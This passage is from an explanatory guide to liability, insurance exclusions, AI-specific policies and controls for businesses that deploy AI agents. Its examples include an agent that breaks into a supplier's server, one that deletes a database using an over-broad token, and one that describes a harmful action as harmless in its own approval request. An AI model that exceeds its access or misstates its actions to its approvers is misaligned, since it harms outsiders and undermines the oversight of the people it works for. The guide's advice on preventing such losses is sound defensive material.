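A business can also buy the finished work instead of the agent. Mondaq's *Key Contract Issues In Agentic AI Implementation And Integration Deals* describes service providers that run a whole business process for a customer and use agents internally. The retailer could pay such a provider to reorder its stock and hold the provider to delivery targets. The service provider would choose the agent, give it credentials and sign the AI provider's terms. The retailer would have less control and probably pay more, and it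 could still be liable if it chose or supervised the service provider carelessly.

### Terms with the business's own customers

A business can also limit what it promises its own customers. Barnes Law suggests defining what the AI service is for, giving realistic warranties, requiring human review where it matters, and drafting exclusions carefully.

This works best between companies. A software firm that gets no promise of accuracy from its AI provider shouldn't promise accuracy to its clients. But copying the provider's liability cap into client contracts doesn't fully protect the firm. Suppose it has 50 clients that each pay $200 a month, and it pays its provider $400 a month. If every contract caps liability at twelve months of fees, one bad update could cost the firm $2,400 per client, or $120,000 in total, while it could recover at most $4,800 from its provider.

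Consumers are harder to bind. The shoe shop could write under every chat that only staff can confirm a refund. A customer who saw the notice would have a weaker case, but a state could still treat a wrong answer as misleading. The notice would also make the agent less useful, since customers would have to ask staff again.

None of these terms would bind a stranger whose server the agent hacks. The retailer was luckier than most because it already had a contract with the supplier. If that contract had included a mutual cap on losses from automated systems, the retailer might have saved several hundred thousand dollars.

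### AI exclusions in ordinary insurance

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes descriptions of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

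| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A warehouse robot run by an agent hurts a visitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written ad defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under coverage for products and completed work | A heater with a built-in agent overheats and burns a customer's floor |

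Verisk's general liability exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. An agent built on a large language model fits that definition, even if its job is to move robots.

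It is harder to tell which insurers use these exclusions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports on an analysis of forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January 1 and April 21. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings on generative AI, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. Regulators had approved over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. But filing a form only allows an insurer to use it, and the insurer may add it to a few risky accounts or to none.

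About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a main policy reaches its limit. If the visitor hurt by the robot won $3 million, the warehouse's main insurer might pay the first $1 million and its excess insurer nothing.

In 2025, several insurers introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for certain professional, directors' and fiduciary policies, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Berkley's wording excludes any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". If an accounting firm's policy had that exclusion and its AI agent emailed a client's tax return to a stranger, the insurer would have a strong argument for refusing to pay, even if the agent were a small feature in someone else's software.

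According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, such exclusions are likely to spread to more types of policy. Insurance brokers have objected. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that coverage usually depends on what the plaintiff claims, not on the technology. A rejected job applicant's discrimination claim would fall under employment insurance, while a leak of the same applicant's résumé would fall under cyber insurance. If both policies have exclusions, the business may have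 no cover for either. Fenwick advises companies to read all their policies together before renewing.

### Would insurance cover an agent's hacking?

The hacked supplier is in the best position. Its cyber policy would typically cover unauthorized access to its systems whether a person or an agent broke in, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the UK disputes firm Stewarts. That cover does little for the retailer, because an insurer that has paid the supplier can usually sue whoever caused the loss.

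The retailer's cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover an attack by its agent on someone else. Stewarts thinks a policy that includes "system failure" might cover such an attack, but a system failure would be hard to show when the agent acted outside the retailer's systems.

**Professional insurance**, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, is more promising. It generally pays only if the insured business committed a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the attack. The retailer could therefore end up denying the supplier's accusation of carelessness while relying on that accusation to get its insurer to pay. Many retailers don't buy this insurance, because it is designed for companies that sell advice, technology or other professional services.

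**General liability insurance.** Stewarts says general liability insurance might cover claims by strangers, depending on the legal basis of the claim. In the United States it would rarely help, because the standard policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The supplier's corrupted order records would usually fall outside the policy with or without an AI exclusion. The new ISO forms therefore matter much less to a business mainly worried about hacking or wrong answers on refunds than to one whose agent could injure someone.

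Many policies also exclude intentional acts. An insurer might argue that the agent meant to break in, and the retailer would reply that it neither wanted nor expected a break-in. Stewarts thinks the policyholder should start from the position that intent is a human state of mind, but courts haven't settled the point. Gervais and Nay propose attributing an agent's intent to the company behind it, which would help victims sue but might also give insurers a reason not to pay.

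The business's share of the loss also depends on how its insurer counts attacks. If an agent breaks into 30 companies and the policy has a $25,000 deductible per event, the business pays $25,000 if the insurer treats the break-ins as one event and up to $750,000 if it treats them as 30. But counting them separately might allow a higher total payout.

### Policies sold for AI failures

The closest match for a small business using agents is a policy from Cowbell, which goes on sale on January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review, it is for small and medium-sized US businesses and covers both their own losses and outsiders' claims when AI exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. It can also cover misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. A buyer should ask how the policy defines "required approval". If the shoe shop has never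 required approval for refunds, that part of the coverage may not apply when an agent pays a bad one.

Testudo, which sells insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for third-party claims over generative AI, including claims for financial losses from wrong answers. Big “I” reports that the policy is for companies that use a vendor's AI, and that Testudo won't insure developers or companies that customize a foundation model into their own system. The shoe shop would therefore fit, but a parts distributor that built an agent on OpenAI's model might not.

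Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The article describes a severe shortage of AI insurance, mostly for AI companies facing claims in the billions. The retailer's worst result was $1,250,000, so its problem would be price and conditions, not a shortage of cover. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before covering it, and a business that rents an agent may need its provider's help with those tests.

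Before buying any of these policies, a business should ask whether the policy covers what the business would owe its provider under an indemnity. Liability policies often exclude obligations a company took on by contract, which could leave the retailer's $550,000 uninsured.

Insurers also ask about controls. In a discussion summarized in Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), company lawyers reported that some insurers adjust prices and limits based on the answers. A business should describe its controls accurately, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the application was wrong.

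### Controls that prevent losses

Of these measures, only controls can prevent the harm. They would also help under the Hawley–Murphy bill's operator test, because a business that identified a risk and took sensible steps against it is hard to call reckless. But they don't release a business from an indemnity.

**Narrow credentials.** An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only one action. If PocketOS's token had allowed only changes to web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete a database. The retailer would also have had to remove the supplier's password from its old spreadsheet, because an agent with few credentials of its own may find others. When agents share credentials, a company that shuts one down can't tell which permissions the others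 still need.

**Human approval.** A person should approve any agent action that can't be undone. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes software that can roll back an agent's changes to files and databases, but bank transfers and actions in other companies' systems are much harder to reverse. For example, a business can let an agent edit draft invoices freely but require a manager's approval before the agent pays them.

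Human approval of an agent's actions is weak evidence of care if nobody properly checks the requests. Shumaker imagines an employee who gets 45 requests in ten minutes and clicks "approve" to make them stop. The agent may also write the request and describe a harmful action as harmless. The approval screen should show the exact recipient, amount or command, and the agent should ask rarely enough that people read what they approve.

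**Spending and volume limits** work even when nobody is watching. With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent that bought a thousand chairs instead of ten would have stopped at 20, and the mistake would have cost $1,000 instead of $99,000. Limits do little against a single serious act, such as one login to a stranger's server.

**Logs.** A log lets the business find a mistake early and later prove what happened. Help Net Security gives the example of a lender's agent that rejects an applicant, with a lawyer asking why two years later. The lender needs to know which version of the model and instructions was running that day, what data the agent saw, and which policy applied. A copy of the agent's final settings wouldn't show this. Observer adds that when several agents work together, each company's log may miss what one agent passed to the next, so the business should record those exchanges too.

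A business can keep an **inventory** of its agents, since it can't restrict one it doesn't know about, as the parts distributor with the secretive salesperson learned. The lawyers in the Legal 500 discussion found a complete list very hard to make, because employees build agents themselves and vendors add them to existing products. A partial list is still useful if it names someone responsible for each agent. The Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM) passes on advice to name that person before the agent starts work. Shumaker also recommends giving a named employee the authority to shut an agent down immediately.

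### When records hurt the business

The same records can prove recklessness. The parts distributor's owner ignored the IT manager's warning, and that warning would be the supplier's strongest evidence.

Shumaker similarly warns that an agent that searches a company's software may find more security flaws than the staff can fix, and that a list of known, unfixed flaws can support a negligence claim. The firm recommends ranking the flaws and recording why some had to wait. A note such as "low risk, no customer data, fix by June" is much better evidence than an unopened alert.

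Keeping fewer records would be a mistake, because a business would discover problems later and have less evidence that it had been careful. US courts can also punish a business for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. It can reasonably delete old logs on a fixed schedule, especially if they contain customers' personal data, as long as it stops when a dispute begins.

Written rules carry a similar risk. If a company's policy requires two people to approve every payment over $10,000 and nobody follows it, a plaintiff can use the policy to show that the company knew what it should have done. A small firm is therefore better off writing a few rules it will follow than copying a long list from a bank.

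### A small firm without bargaining power or insurance

The shoe shop can't negotiate with Meta. Insurance may also cost too much or exclude the risks the shop most wants covered. The shop can still limit the agent to questions about sizes, stock and opening hours, and have staff handle refunds.

The shop could also read 20 chats every Friday. In the earlier example, a hundred customers recovered $120 each over the agent's wrong answer on returns. If the shop had caught the error after eight customers and honored what the agent had told them, it would have paid $960. Those customers would have had no reason to sue, and the state would have had much less reason to investigate.

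The owner can limit their personal losses by running the shop through a limited liability company. A large judgment or indemnity could still bankrupt the company, but the owner usually wouldn't lose their house unless they had personally caused the harm or guaranteed the debt.

The shop can also do without the agent, or use it only to draft replies that an employee sends. Suppose the full agent saves $800 a month in wages, and refund questions account for a fifth of that. Sending those questions to staff would cost the shop $1,920 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of a refund dispute like the earlier one, which cost the shop $92,000, the average loss is $920 a year. Letting the agent answer everything would therefore save money on average, but a shop with $40,000 in the bank wouldn't survive that dispute, so it has good reason to pay the $1,920, much as it pays for fire insurance.
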